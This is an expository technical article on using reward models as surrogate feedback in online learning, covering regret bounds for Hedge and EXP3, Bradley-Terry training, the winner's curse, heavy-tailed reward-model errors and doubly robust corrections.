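# Reward models as a substitute for full-information feedback, and the errors they bring

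## What a learner is told about its answers, and what a reward model adds

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. Developers train it on human judgements of which outputs are better, then use its scores in place of further judgements, either to train a language model or to pick one of several answers that the language model has drafted. This saves human labour, since a person may need minutes to judge an answer and a reward model needs a fraction of a second. A second benefit is that a reward model changes the kind of feedback the learner gets. In online learning theory, which deals with repeated decisions, the kind of feedback limits how fast any learner can improve.

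### The repeated game

Suppose a language model answers customers' questions about a piece of software over $T$ rounds. In round $t$, it receives a prompt $x_t$ and returns one output $y_t$ out of $K$ candidates. That output earns a true reward $r_t(y_t)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how good the answer is by the standard that matters. Here, the reward could be 1 if the answer fixes the customer's problem and 0 if it does not.

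In the simplest version, every customer asks the same question, "Why won't the program start?", and the model chooses among 1,000 stock answers. An answer's reward still changes from round to round, because customers have different machines and each update brings new faults. The guarantees of the theory used here hold for any sequence of rewards, even one that an opponent of the learner chose before the first round, so theorists call the setting adversarial.

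No learner can match the best answer in every single round of such a game, so the usual yardstick is more modest. Regret is the total reward of some fixed alternative, the comparator, minus the total reward of the learner:

$$R_T=\max_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y_t).$$

The comparator in this formula is the single stock answer that would have done best over the whole run. A regret of 200 over 10,000 customers means that the learner solved 200 fewer problems than that answer would have. Low regret does not mean the answers are good, since regret is zero when all 1,000 stock answers are useless.

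When the questions differ, a single fixed answer makes little sense as a comparator. *Efficient and robust algorithms for adversarial linear contextual bandits* (Neu and Olkhovskaya, 2020) instead uses the best fixed policy, where a policy is a rule $\pi$ that assigns an output to each prompt and stays the same throughout. The first sum then becomes $\sum_t r_t(\pi(x_t))$.

The learner also has to randomise, because an adversary can work out any deterministic rule's next choice and give that output 0 and all the others 1. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example in which the rule is to return whichever answer has the highest total so far. If two answers alternate in being right, this rule can pick the wrong one almost every time. It then scores almost nothing, while either answer alone would have scored about half the maximum. The algorithms below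 draw their outputs at random, and their bounds are on expected regret.

### When the learner sees every reward

Under full-information feedback, the learner finds out after each round what reward every possible output would have earned. The standard algorithm for this case is Hedge, also known as exponential weights. Freund and Schapire (1995) introduce it in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* with the example of a gambler who lets his friends bet on races for him. Before each race, he divides his stake among them according to how well they have been doing. Afterwards he can see how all of them did, including those he gave almost nothing. To provide this feedback at the support desk, a supervisor would have to mark all 1,000 stock answers for each customer's machine.

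Hedge keeps a weight $w_t(y)$ for each output. All weights start at 1, and each round has two steps:

$$p_t(y)=\frac{w_t(y)}{\sum_{z} w_t(z)},\qquad w_{t+1}(y)=w_t(y)\,e^{\eta\, r_t(y)}.$$

The learner draws an answer from the distribution $p_t$, sees the reward for every answer, and multiplies each answer's weight by a factor that grows with its reward. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much a single round changes the weights. For 10,000 rounds and 1,000 answers, the best setting is about 0.074, so a success raises an answer's weight by just under 8 per cent. If one answer worked every time and the others never did, its share of the total weight would rise from one in a thousand to about a half in 93 rounds.

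The regret bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let $W_t$ be the sum of all weights. At the end this sum is at least as large as the weight of the best output alone, which is $e^{\eta G}$ if $G$ is that output's total reward. In the other direction, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma implies that $\ln W_t$ rises in each round by at most $\eta$ times the learner's expected reward, plus $\eta^2/8$. Since $W_1=K$, combining the two facts leaves

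$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the choice $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$ turns the right-hand side into

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln K}.$$

*Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives the bound for rewards between 0 and $B$, where it is $B$ times as large. This bound is close to the best possible. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a game in which every reward is a fair coin flip. Every learner then earns $T/2$ on average, while the output with the highest total reward among the $K$ earns about $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$ more than that when $T$ and $K$ are large.

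The dependence on $K$ is what makes Hedge attractive. With 10,000 customers and 1,000 answers the bound is about 186, or less than 2 per cent of the rewards at stake. A million answers would raise it only to 263. The logarithm also makes room for policies. Hedge can put its weights on $N$ policies instead of on outputs, and then $\ln N$ replaces $\ln K$. If customers ask 100 different questions and each has 1,000 possible answers, there are $1{,}000^{100}$ policies, yet the bound is only about 1,860. (Running a separate copy of Hedge for each question comes to the same thing, so nobody has to list the policies.)

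### When the learner sees one reward

A real support desk has no such supervisor. The customer reports whether the answer worked, and nobody finds out how the other 999 would have done. This is bandit feedback, in which the learner sees only the reward of the output it chose in each round. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines learns only the payout of the one he plays.

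Hedge cannot run on this feedback because its update needs a reward for every output. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, got around the obstacle by filling in the missing rewards with estimates. Their algorithm, EXP3, uses

$$\hat r_t(y)=\begin{cases} r_t(y)/p_t(y) & \text{if } y=y_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Dividing by the probability compensates for how seldom the learner tries an output. The learner tries output $y$ with probability $p_t(y)$, so the estimate's average is $p_t(y)\cdot r_t(y)/p_t(y)=r_t(y)$, the true reward. This makes the estimate unbiased for every output, including those the learner did not try. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls the result an "imaginary full information feedback". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains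 that unbiasedness also lets a guarantee about the estimated rewards carry over to the real ones. The guarantee must be adversarial because, as Hartline points out, the estimates depend on the learner's own changing probabilities and so do not follow a fixed distribution, even if the real rewards do.

The problem with this estimate is its high variance. Suppose a stock answer has a true reward of 0.8 and the learner picks it one time in a thousand. The learner's estimate of that reward is 800 in the rounds when it picks the answer and 0 in all the others. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 25, while the reward itself can only lie between 0 and 1.

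Most modern treatments, such as *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), run EXP3 on losses, with the loss defined as one minus the reward. The change looks cosmetic and is not. An output that the learner tries can only lose weight relative to the rest, so the learner drifts towards untried outputs without any special provision. With rewards the output it tries gains weight, the learner can get stuck on a mediocre answer, and Auer and colleagues had to mix in some uniformly random choices to prevent that. For the loss version, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove the bound

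$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\sqrt{2TK\ln K}.$$

Here $K$ appears outside the logarithm. The proof runs much like the one for Hedge, except that one term contains the average squared size of the losses the algorithm works with. Real losses keep that term below 1 per round. Inverse-probability estimates can push it up to $K$. (The bound concerns the average over the learner's random draws, and single runs of EXP3 can go much worse. A variant, EXP3.P, controls single runs as well, at the cost of a larger constant and a small deliberate bias in the estimates.)

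The table compares the bounds for 10,000 rounds. The last column is a lower bound. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that every bandit algorithm has at least this much regret for some set of reward distributions.

| Outputs $K$ | Hedge, at most | EXP3, at most | Any bandit learner, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 679 | 16 |
| 100 | 152 | 3,035 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 11,754 | 158 |
| 10,000 | 215 | 42,919 | 500 |

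With 1,000 outputs and 10,000 customers, the EXP3 bound on regret is about 11,750. Even a learner that fails every customer can lose at most 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. It falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 13,800 customers, and it takes 40 million to reach the regret per customer that Hedge guarantees after 10,000.

The evidence that bandit feedback is harder comes from the growth of the lower bound, since a vacuous upper bound does not show that a bandit learner must do badly. The lower bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{TK}$. At 1,000 answers it is 158, which is below Hedge's upper bound, but at 10,000 answers it is 500, more than twice Hedge's upper bound. The reason is that with 10,000 rounds and 1,000 answers, the learner can try each answer only about ten times, too few to reliably distinguish an answer that works half the time from one that works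 80 per cent of the time. Better algorithms than EXP3 exist, but they remove only the factor $\sqrt{\ln K}$ from its upper bound.

Classification problems, where each question has one right label, show a similar gap. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) compares a learner that sees the correct label after each guess with one that is told only whether its guess was right. With $k$ labels, the second learner's best achievable number of mistakes is at most about $k$ times the first's, and for some problems it is that high.

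### Training a reward model on comparisons

A reward model is another way to fill in the missing entries. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to return a single number, the score $s(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. It is trained on true labels, which are direct observations of the true reward or of which of two outputs has more of it. Labels are usually pairwise comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale. For example, a labeller reads the question "Why won't the program start?" with two answers and marks the better one.

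The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank competitors from the results of their matches, connects scores to comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)}+e^{s(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer should win 73 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, the loss is

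$$-\ln\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the winner's score is already 2 higher than the loser's, the loss is 0.13 and the training step barely changes either score. If the winner's score is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13, and the step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by much more.

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss, so scores can't be compared across prompts. This is harmless for Hedge, because a constant added to all the rewards in a round cancels when the algorithm normalises its weights. The scale of the scores is a more serious problem. Bradley-Terry scores measure how reliably people prefer one answer to another, not how much better it is. An answer might win 95 per cent of its comparisons because it has one fewer typo or because it doesn't delete the customer's files,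 and the fitted lead is about 2.9 in both cases.

### Scoring every candidate

To use a reward model in place of full-information feedback, the learner scores every candidate output with the model in each round, rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and runs the full-information algorithm on them as if they were the true rewards. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound falls from EXP3's 11,750 to Hedge's 186, and no customer has to receive a bad answer for the learner to find out that it is bad.

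An exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* helps to explain why it is so useful to score outputs the learner didn't return. Suppose the rewards of each output follow a fixed distribution, and the learner still sees only one reward per round but may ask for the reward of an output other than the one it returned. Its regret then stops growing with the number of rounds, as it would under full information, whereas under ordinary bandit feedback it keeps growing. In that setting, seeing only one reward per round does less damage than seeing rewards only for returned outputs. A reward model removes the second restriction, since it can score an answer that no customer ever gets.

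The learner can also compute scores before it answers, whereas rewards come only afterward. It can therefore return the candidate with the highest score, a method called best-of-$N$ when the candidates are $N$ samples from a language model. Hedge is still useful when scoring has to happen after the answer, for instance because scoring a thousand candidates would take longer than a customer will wait.

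However, the bound of 186 applies to surrogate regret, which is the comparator's total score minus the learner's. True regret is the same difference in true rewards, and nothing so far connects the two. Neu and Olkhovskaya mention the same caveat about earlier bandit algorithms that optimise a surrogate loss, where the good rate holds only for the surrogate. The substitution differs from real full-information feedback in two ways.

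The reward model's scores are estimates, and their errors behave differently from those of EXP3's estimates. An inverse-probability estimate is far off in any one round but right on average, so its errors tend to cancel over many rounds. A reward model that overrates a stock answer by 0.1 does so every time that answer comes up, and the loss can grow in proportion to $T$. Choosing the answer with the highest score makes this worse, because it favors answers the model overrates. If 1,000 answers all have a true reward of 0.5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model is fairly accurate on each answer, but the top score will be about 0.82 on average.

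The other gap is that a reward model cannot score every possible answer. It can score a list of 1,000 stock answers, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. The regret bound would still be informative with that many answers, because it depends on the natural logarithm of their number, which is only about 1,080. For 10,000 rounds of a single repeated question, Hedge's bound would be roughly 2,300. But the algorithm needs a score for each answer, and no computer can produce $10^{470}$ of them.

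In practice, then, "every output" means every output that somebody samples and scores. The samples come from a base policy, which is the language model before any optimisation against the reward model, so they rarely include answers that the base policy rarely writes. If the base policy produces the correct fix once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 samples contains that fix less than 10 per cent of the time. When the fix is missing, the learner can have zero regret relative to the sampled answers and still leave the customer with a program that will not start.

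## Writing the reward model's error into the regret bound

Hedge's bound of 186 limits surrogate regret, but a support desk cares about solved problems. A bound on true regret also has to include the reward model's errors, and one line of algebra shows how they enter the bound.

### The three terms

Let $s_t(y)$ be the reward model's score for output $y$ in round $t$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $y^*$ be the comparator, here the stock answer with the highest total true reward. Adding and subtracting the scores of the comparator and of the learner's own output gives

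$$\underbrace{\sum_{t}\big[r_t(y^*)-r_t(y_t)\big]}_{\text{true regret}}=\underbrace{\sum_{t}\big[s_t(y^*)-s_t(y_t)\big]}_{\text{surrogate regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t}\big[r_t(y^*)-s_t(y^*)\big]}_{\text{underrating of the comparator}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t}\big[s_t(y_t)-r_t(y_t)\big]}_{\text{overrating of the learner's outputs}}.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any reward model, however inaccurate. If the comparator is a policy, $\pi(x_t)$ replaces $y^*$.

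Suppose the comparator, the best stock answer, would have solved 7,000 of 10,000 customers' problems, and the reward model gives it a total score of 6,800. The learner's answers score 6,700 in total but solve only 6,100 problems. Surrogate regret is only 100, but true regret is 900, because the model's total score is 200 too low for the comparator and 600 too high for the learner's answers.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves the same decomposition for a harder problem, in which a learner works from a fixed set of past data and each decision affects the next. Surrogate regret appears there as "optimization error". If the scores are available before the learner answers, it can eliminate this error by returning the top-scoring candidate every time, since no comparator among the candidates can then have a higher total score. Any remaining true regret comes from the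 model's errors.

The learner cannot control the underrating term. If the best answer is a one-line command and the labellers preferred friendly explanations, the model will underrate that answer whatever algorithm runs on the scores. The overrating term does depend on the learner, and it is the hardest of the three to control because the learner chooses its outputs using the same scores that contain the errors. The paper calls this term "spurious correlation".

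### Errors that cancel

Let $e_t(y)=s_t(y)-r_t(y)$ be the model's error on output $y$, positive when the model overrates it. The two error terms then combine into

$$\sum_{t}\big[e_t(y_t)-e_t(y^*)\big],$$

so only the difference between two errors on the same prompt matters. A model that overrates every answer to "Why won't the program start?" by 0.2 does no harm, because it flatters the comparator as much as the learner's choice. A model that overrates only the long answers by 0.2 can cost the learner 0.2 in each round.

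This fits how developers train reward models, since comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shift each model's scores so that the initial policy's outputs score zero on average before they compare models. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise measures a reward model's error after subtracting the constant that minimizes that error.

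The cancellation can fail in two ways. If the rescaling clips scores at 1, a shared error of 0.3 gives answers worth 0.75 and 0.95 the same score. And if the desk passes a question to a human whenever the best score falls below 0.4, a shared error changes which customers get a human.

### A small error over many rounds

Suppose that no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, in either direction, for any output. Then the model can underrate the comparator by at most $\varepsilon$ per round and overrate the learner's output by at most $\varepsilon$, which gives

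$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln K}+2\varepsilon T.$$

The factor of 2 already appears in a single choice. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.05$ and two answers are worth 0.70 and 0.60. The model may score both at 0.65, and a learner that breaks the tie the wrong way loses $0.10=2\varepsilon$. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use the same fact, that if every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, the choice with the highest estimate is within $2\delta$ of the best.

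With 1,000 stock answers and an error of at most 0.05 on each, the two parts of the bound are as follows.

| Rounds $T$ | Learning term | Error term | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 10 | 0.286 |
| 345 | 35 | 35 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 186 | 1,000 | 0.119 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,858 | 100,000 | 0.102 |

The learning term grows with the square root of $T$ and the error term with $T$ itself, so the error term becomes the larger one after $\ln K/(8\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, about 345 here. Cutting the reward model's error to a fifth, 0.01, would delay this only until about 8,600 rounds. A busy support desk would reach either number of rounds quickly. As more rounds follow, reward-model error comes to make up nearly all of the bound, and a better learning algorithm could hardly improve it.

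Regret per round falls towards 0.10 and stops there. EXP3, which learns slowly from customers' own reports, has no such floor. Its bound starts far higher but becomes the lower of the two after about 1.3 million rounds.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the loss

Without true labels, no algorithm can detect the reward model's errors and work around them. The proof uses only two answers, A and B, each of which the reward model scores at 0.5 in every round.

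In the first world, A is worth $0.5+\varepsilon$ and B is worth $0.5-\varepsilon$. In the second world, the values are swapped. The reward model's error is $\varepsilon$ on both answers in both worlds. A learner that sees only the scores gets the same information in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Let $n$ be the average number of rounds in which it returns A, taken over its random draws. Its regret is $2\varepsilon(T-n)$ in the first world and $2\varepsilon n$ in the second. These sum to $2\varepsilon T$ for any $n$, so its regret is at least $\varepsilon T$ in at least one of the worlds. With an error of 0.05 and 10,000 customers, that is 500 unsolved problems.

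The unavoidable loss grows with the number of answers. Suppose the model scores all 1,000 stock answers at 0.5, and there are 1,000 possible worlds, each with a different answer worth 0.55 and the rest worth 0.45. The learner can do no better than guess which world it is in. Averaged over the worlds, it loses $2\varepsilon T(1-1/K)$, or 999 over 10,000 rounds. The upper bound's error term was 1,000, so a better algorithm or a sharper proof could reduce it very little.

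Theorists study this kind of problem as partial monitoring, a class of games where the learner gets some signal in each round but may never see its reward. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) complete a classification of all such games with finitely many actions and outcomes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is either zero or grows like $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$. They call games where it grows like $T$ hopeless, and give the example of a two-action game in which the signal is always the same. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains that such games are hopeless because they always contain different actions, each possibly the best, that the learner cannot tell apart.

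Access to informative feedback is enough to change a problem's regret class, even when getting it incurs a loss. In another of Lattimore and Szepesvári's examples, a spam filter never learns whether its guesses were right, but it can answer "don't know", which incurs a fixed loss and gives it informative feedback. If that loss is positive but at most half the loss from a wrong guess, regret grows only like $\sqrt T$, and if it is higher, regret grows like $T^{2/3}$.

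Regret also depends on how the learner uses the true rewards it sees. Suppose it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the output, but the best such sum is off by up to $\varepsilon$. The assumption lets the learner estimate rewards for outputs it has never tried. But when there are many outputs, it also adds a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ to the regret, which *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) calls the "price of misspecification". In the bound that Neu and Olkhovskaya prove for adversarial losses, this term is $2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$. With 25 features and an error of 0.01, it comes to 0.1 per round, which equals the regret added above by a reward model with an error of 0.05. EXP3 avoids the term because it never infers one output's reward from another's. Unbiased corrections, which use true labels to adjust the reward model's scores,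 are meant to avoid it while still using those scores.

### Why the chosen output has a larger error than most

The bound of $2\varepsilon T$ assumes a limit on the error of every score, which developers rarely know. They usually have only an average error over typical outputs, but a learner that picks high-scoring outputs is picking atypical ones.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the candidates' true values and the independent errors added by the reward model are all Gaussian. Suppose both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (These values are not confined to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages $1.41\times3.24\approx4.6$.

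To find what the winner is worth, Gao and colleagues derive the expected true value $V$ of an output given its score $S$. With both means at zero it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S]=S\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

where $X$ is the error. Here the fraction is one half. A winner that scores 4.6 is worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error, more than twice the standard deviation of the model's errors.

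If the comparator returns the truly best of the 1,000 candidates, its choice is worth 3.24 on average. The comparator picks it without using the scores, so its average error is zero and its average score is also 3.24. The learner's average score is 4.58, so its surrogate regret is $3.24-4.58=-1.34$, and judged by the scores it appears to beat the best possible choice. Adding the learner's overrating of 2.29 and the comparator's error of zero gives a true regret of 0.95 per round.

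*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the overrating for any number of candidates as

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X)\,(1-\lambda)}\;m_N,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality and $m_N$ is the expected largest of $N$ standard normal draws. For the example above, with $\lambda=0.5$, it comes to 1.1 for 10 candidates, 2.3 for 1,000 and 3.4 for a million. When all the candidates are equally good, $\lambda$ is zero and the winner's whole lead is error.

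In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of an item worth the same to all of them, the one who overestimates it most tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate beats nine others only when they all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. When a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, the effect is called the optimizer's curse, which *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces to papers from 1984 and 2006.

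That paper also has an example with a single candidate. A proposed change makes a system worse by $e$, and the test that measures the change has a standard error of $e$. If the developers accept the change only when the test shows an improvement, the test overstates the change's effect by $1.53e$ on average in the cases where they accept it. A support desk that sends any answer scoring above a threshold makes the same kind of selection.

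In the simple Gaussian case, the curse mostly means that the chosen candidate is worse than its score predicts. True value still rises with the score, so the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice, and halving every score would correct the prediction without changing which candidate wins. Adding candidates also keeps improving the result, though by less than the scores predict.

Hedge makes the same selection more slowly, because the answers that the model overrates every time build up the highest total scores.

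Selection does more damage when the model's estimates are much more uncertain for some outputs than for others. In the bandit example in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, the estimate for each option is the average of its past rewards, so an option with little data has a very uncertain estimate. Suppose 1,000 options are all worth 0, and each observed reward has noise of standard deviation 1. If 999 of them have 100 observations each and the last has only one, the last option has the highest estimate about 37 per cent of the time, and when it does, its estimate is about 1 too high. A learner that subtracted a margin for uncertainty from each estimate would rarely choose it.

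*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model passes the usual checks but recommends a worthless treatment. The model is accurate on average, the data come from random assignment, and fitting and evaluation use separate data. But the model is a straight line, so it recommends the most extreme treatment, where data are sparse and the real outcome is zero. A low average error under the base policy does not rule this out, because the base policy rarely chooses the treatment that optimisation selects.

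### Heavy-tailed errors

The winner's true value depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Gaussian errors have light tails, so an error ten times the standard deviation practically never happens, while heavy-tailed errors occasionally get that large.

If the true values stay as before but the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to keep their standard deviation at 1, about one candidate in 4,500 will now score above 10. A score of 10 could come from an exceptional answer worth 5 with an error of 5, or from an average answer worth 0 with an error of 10. With Gaussian errors, the first explanation would be tens of billions of times as likely as the second, but with these heavy-tailed errors, the second is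 about 18,000 times as likely as the first. An output's expected true value therefore falls back toward the average of 0 as its score rises, from about 0.4 at a score of 10 to about 0.04 at a score of 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They write the score as $X+V$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error, and consider the outputs whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. Their theorem says that

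$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V],$$

so in the limit the highest-scoring outputs are worth no more than an average output. It rests on these assumptions:

- The error and the true value are independent, and the true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them is almost always huge by itself.
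- Very high true values are much rarer than very large errors. Formally, $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ must go to zero for some $p>1$.

The third assumption matters because, if extremely good answers were as common as huge errors, a high score would still be evidence of a good answer. A companion theorem covers errors with sufficiently light tails. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit and is independent of the error, the expected true value of the selected outputs grows without bound as the threshold rises.

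Rewards at the support desk have an upper limit, since a problem is either solved or not. For best-of-$N$ with bounded rewards and independent errors, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the winner's expected true reward as the number of candidates grows. Suppose half of all candidates solve the problem. With Gaussian errors, the share of winners that solve it rises towards 100 per cent. With errors from a Laplace distribution of scale 1, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off at 73 per cent. With Student's t errors, it eventually returns to 50 per cent, no better than picking at random.

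Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 does not help, because best-of-$N$ uses only their order and so picks the same candidate. The decline can also appear only with many candidates. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, true reward had started to fall for t distributions with up to six degrees of freedom but was still rising for the one with thirty. The theory predicts that true reward eventually returns to average in both cases.

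The overrating does not always grow quickly with $N$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the winning score grows no faster than a power of $\ln N$ for a class of distributions that includes the milder heavy-tailed ones. The class excludes distributions with power-law tails, such as Student's t.

### Errors that depend on quality

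Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to fail in practice. In their counterexample, the errors average zero at every level of quality and none has a heavy tail. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to outputs whose value lies between $-1$ and 1. Extreme scores come almost entirely from these middling outputs, so the value of the selected outputs tends to zero, the overall average. Gui and colleagues show that the result can be worse than random selection. If Gaussian errors are most variable for the bad outputs, best-of-$N$ with enough candidates will pick bad outputs.

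For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the trouble starts. Suppose that the scores of both kinds of answer are Gaussian, that right answers score higher by $g$ on average, and that the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is larger by $h$. Best-of-$N$ then first improves and later fails. The best wrong answer's score catches up with the best right answer's at roughly

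$$N=e^{\frac12 (g/h)^2}.$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the crossing is near 3,000 candidates if right answers lead by 2 on average, and near 7 if they lead by 1. The formula is an approximation for large $N$, so the second figure suggests only that the crossing comes after very few candidates.

The evidence on real reward models points to errors that depend on output quality more than to heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal, although one of the Starling tests was ambiguous. A search for sequences that Starling would score highly reached only 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the scores, not the errors. But Gao and colleagues had found that true reward, measured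 by a larger reward model standing in for human judgement, eventually falls under optimisation. Independent light-tailed errors cannot produce such a fall, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains it.

Gui and colleagues looked for the same failure in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 candidates per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the candidates was at least as good as the average candidate. The six exceptions were all on a programming task. For three of those models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program less often than choosing at random. One of the three was Starling-7B, whose choices were correct 16.5 percentage points less often than random ones. It is apparently the same model that had shown no clear sign of heavy tails.

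## Correcting the reward model's scores with true labels

When a support desk answers a customer, it can find out whether the answer worked, which gives it a true label for that answer. If the desk also records how likely it was to send that answer, it can use the label to correct the reward model's scores, while still using those scores for the answers it did not send. The technique comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do.

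### Three estimates from the same log

Suppose each log entry holds the prompt $x_t$, the output $y_t$, its true reward $r_t$ and the probability $p_t(y_t)$ with which the desk chose it. The reward that any output $y$ would have earned in that round then has three standard estimates:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct method:}\quad & s_t(y)\\
\text{inverse probability:}\quad & \frac{\mathbf 1[y_t=y]}{p_t(y)}\,r_t\\
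\text{doubly robust:}\quad & s_t(y)+\frac{\mathbf 1[y_t=y]}{p_t(y)}\,\big(r_t-s_t(y)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathbf 1[y_t=y]$ is 1 if the desk sent $y$ and 0 otherwise. The direct method uses the score unchanged and ignores the label. EXP3 uses the inverse-probability estimate. The doubly robust estimate starts from the score and, if the desk sent $y$, adds the residual (the true reward minus the score) divided by the probability of sending $y$.

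To estimate the value of a whole policy $\pi$, the desk weights each output by how often $\pi$ would choose it and averages over the $n$ log entries. The doubly robust version is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x_t)\,s_t(y)+\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}{p_t(y_t)}\big(r_t-s_t(y_t)\big)\Big].$$

The formula reduces to the direct method without the residual term, and to the inverse-probability estimate when every score is set to zero. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) brought the formula to bandit problems from statistics, where a version for regression dates from 1976.

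Suppose an answer solves the problem half the time. Its labels are 0 or 1, so its true value is 0.5. The reward model scores it 0.9, and the desk sends it to 30 per cent of customers.

| What happens | Probability | Direct method | Inverse probability | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk sends another answer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Desk sends it and it works | 0.15 | 0.90 | 3.33 | 1.23 |
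| Desk sends it and it fails | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0 | −2.10 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance | | 0 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The direct method is wrong by 0.4 in every round, while the other two are right on average and vary a great deal. If the desk has recorded its probabilities correctly, the variance of the doubly robust estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{p}+\frac{1-p}{p}\,\Delta^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward model's error on this answer. The first term comes from the randomness of the labels and equals 0.83 here. The second comes from the model's error and adds 0.37. For the inverse-probability estimate, the answer's true value of 0.5 takes the place of $\Delta$, which adds 0.58 instead. A perfect reward model would bring the doubly robust variance down to 0.83 but no lower, because it still could not predict which customers the answer will help.

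Averaging over rounds reduces the variance but not the direct method's error. In the example, the doubly robust average becomes more accurate than the raw score after eight rounds, and after 1,000 its typical error is about 0.035. With a better reward model, the correction needs more rounds to improve on the raw score. If the score were off by only 0.05, the noise added by the correction would outweigh the bias it removed for the first 335 rounds.

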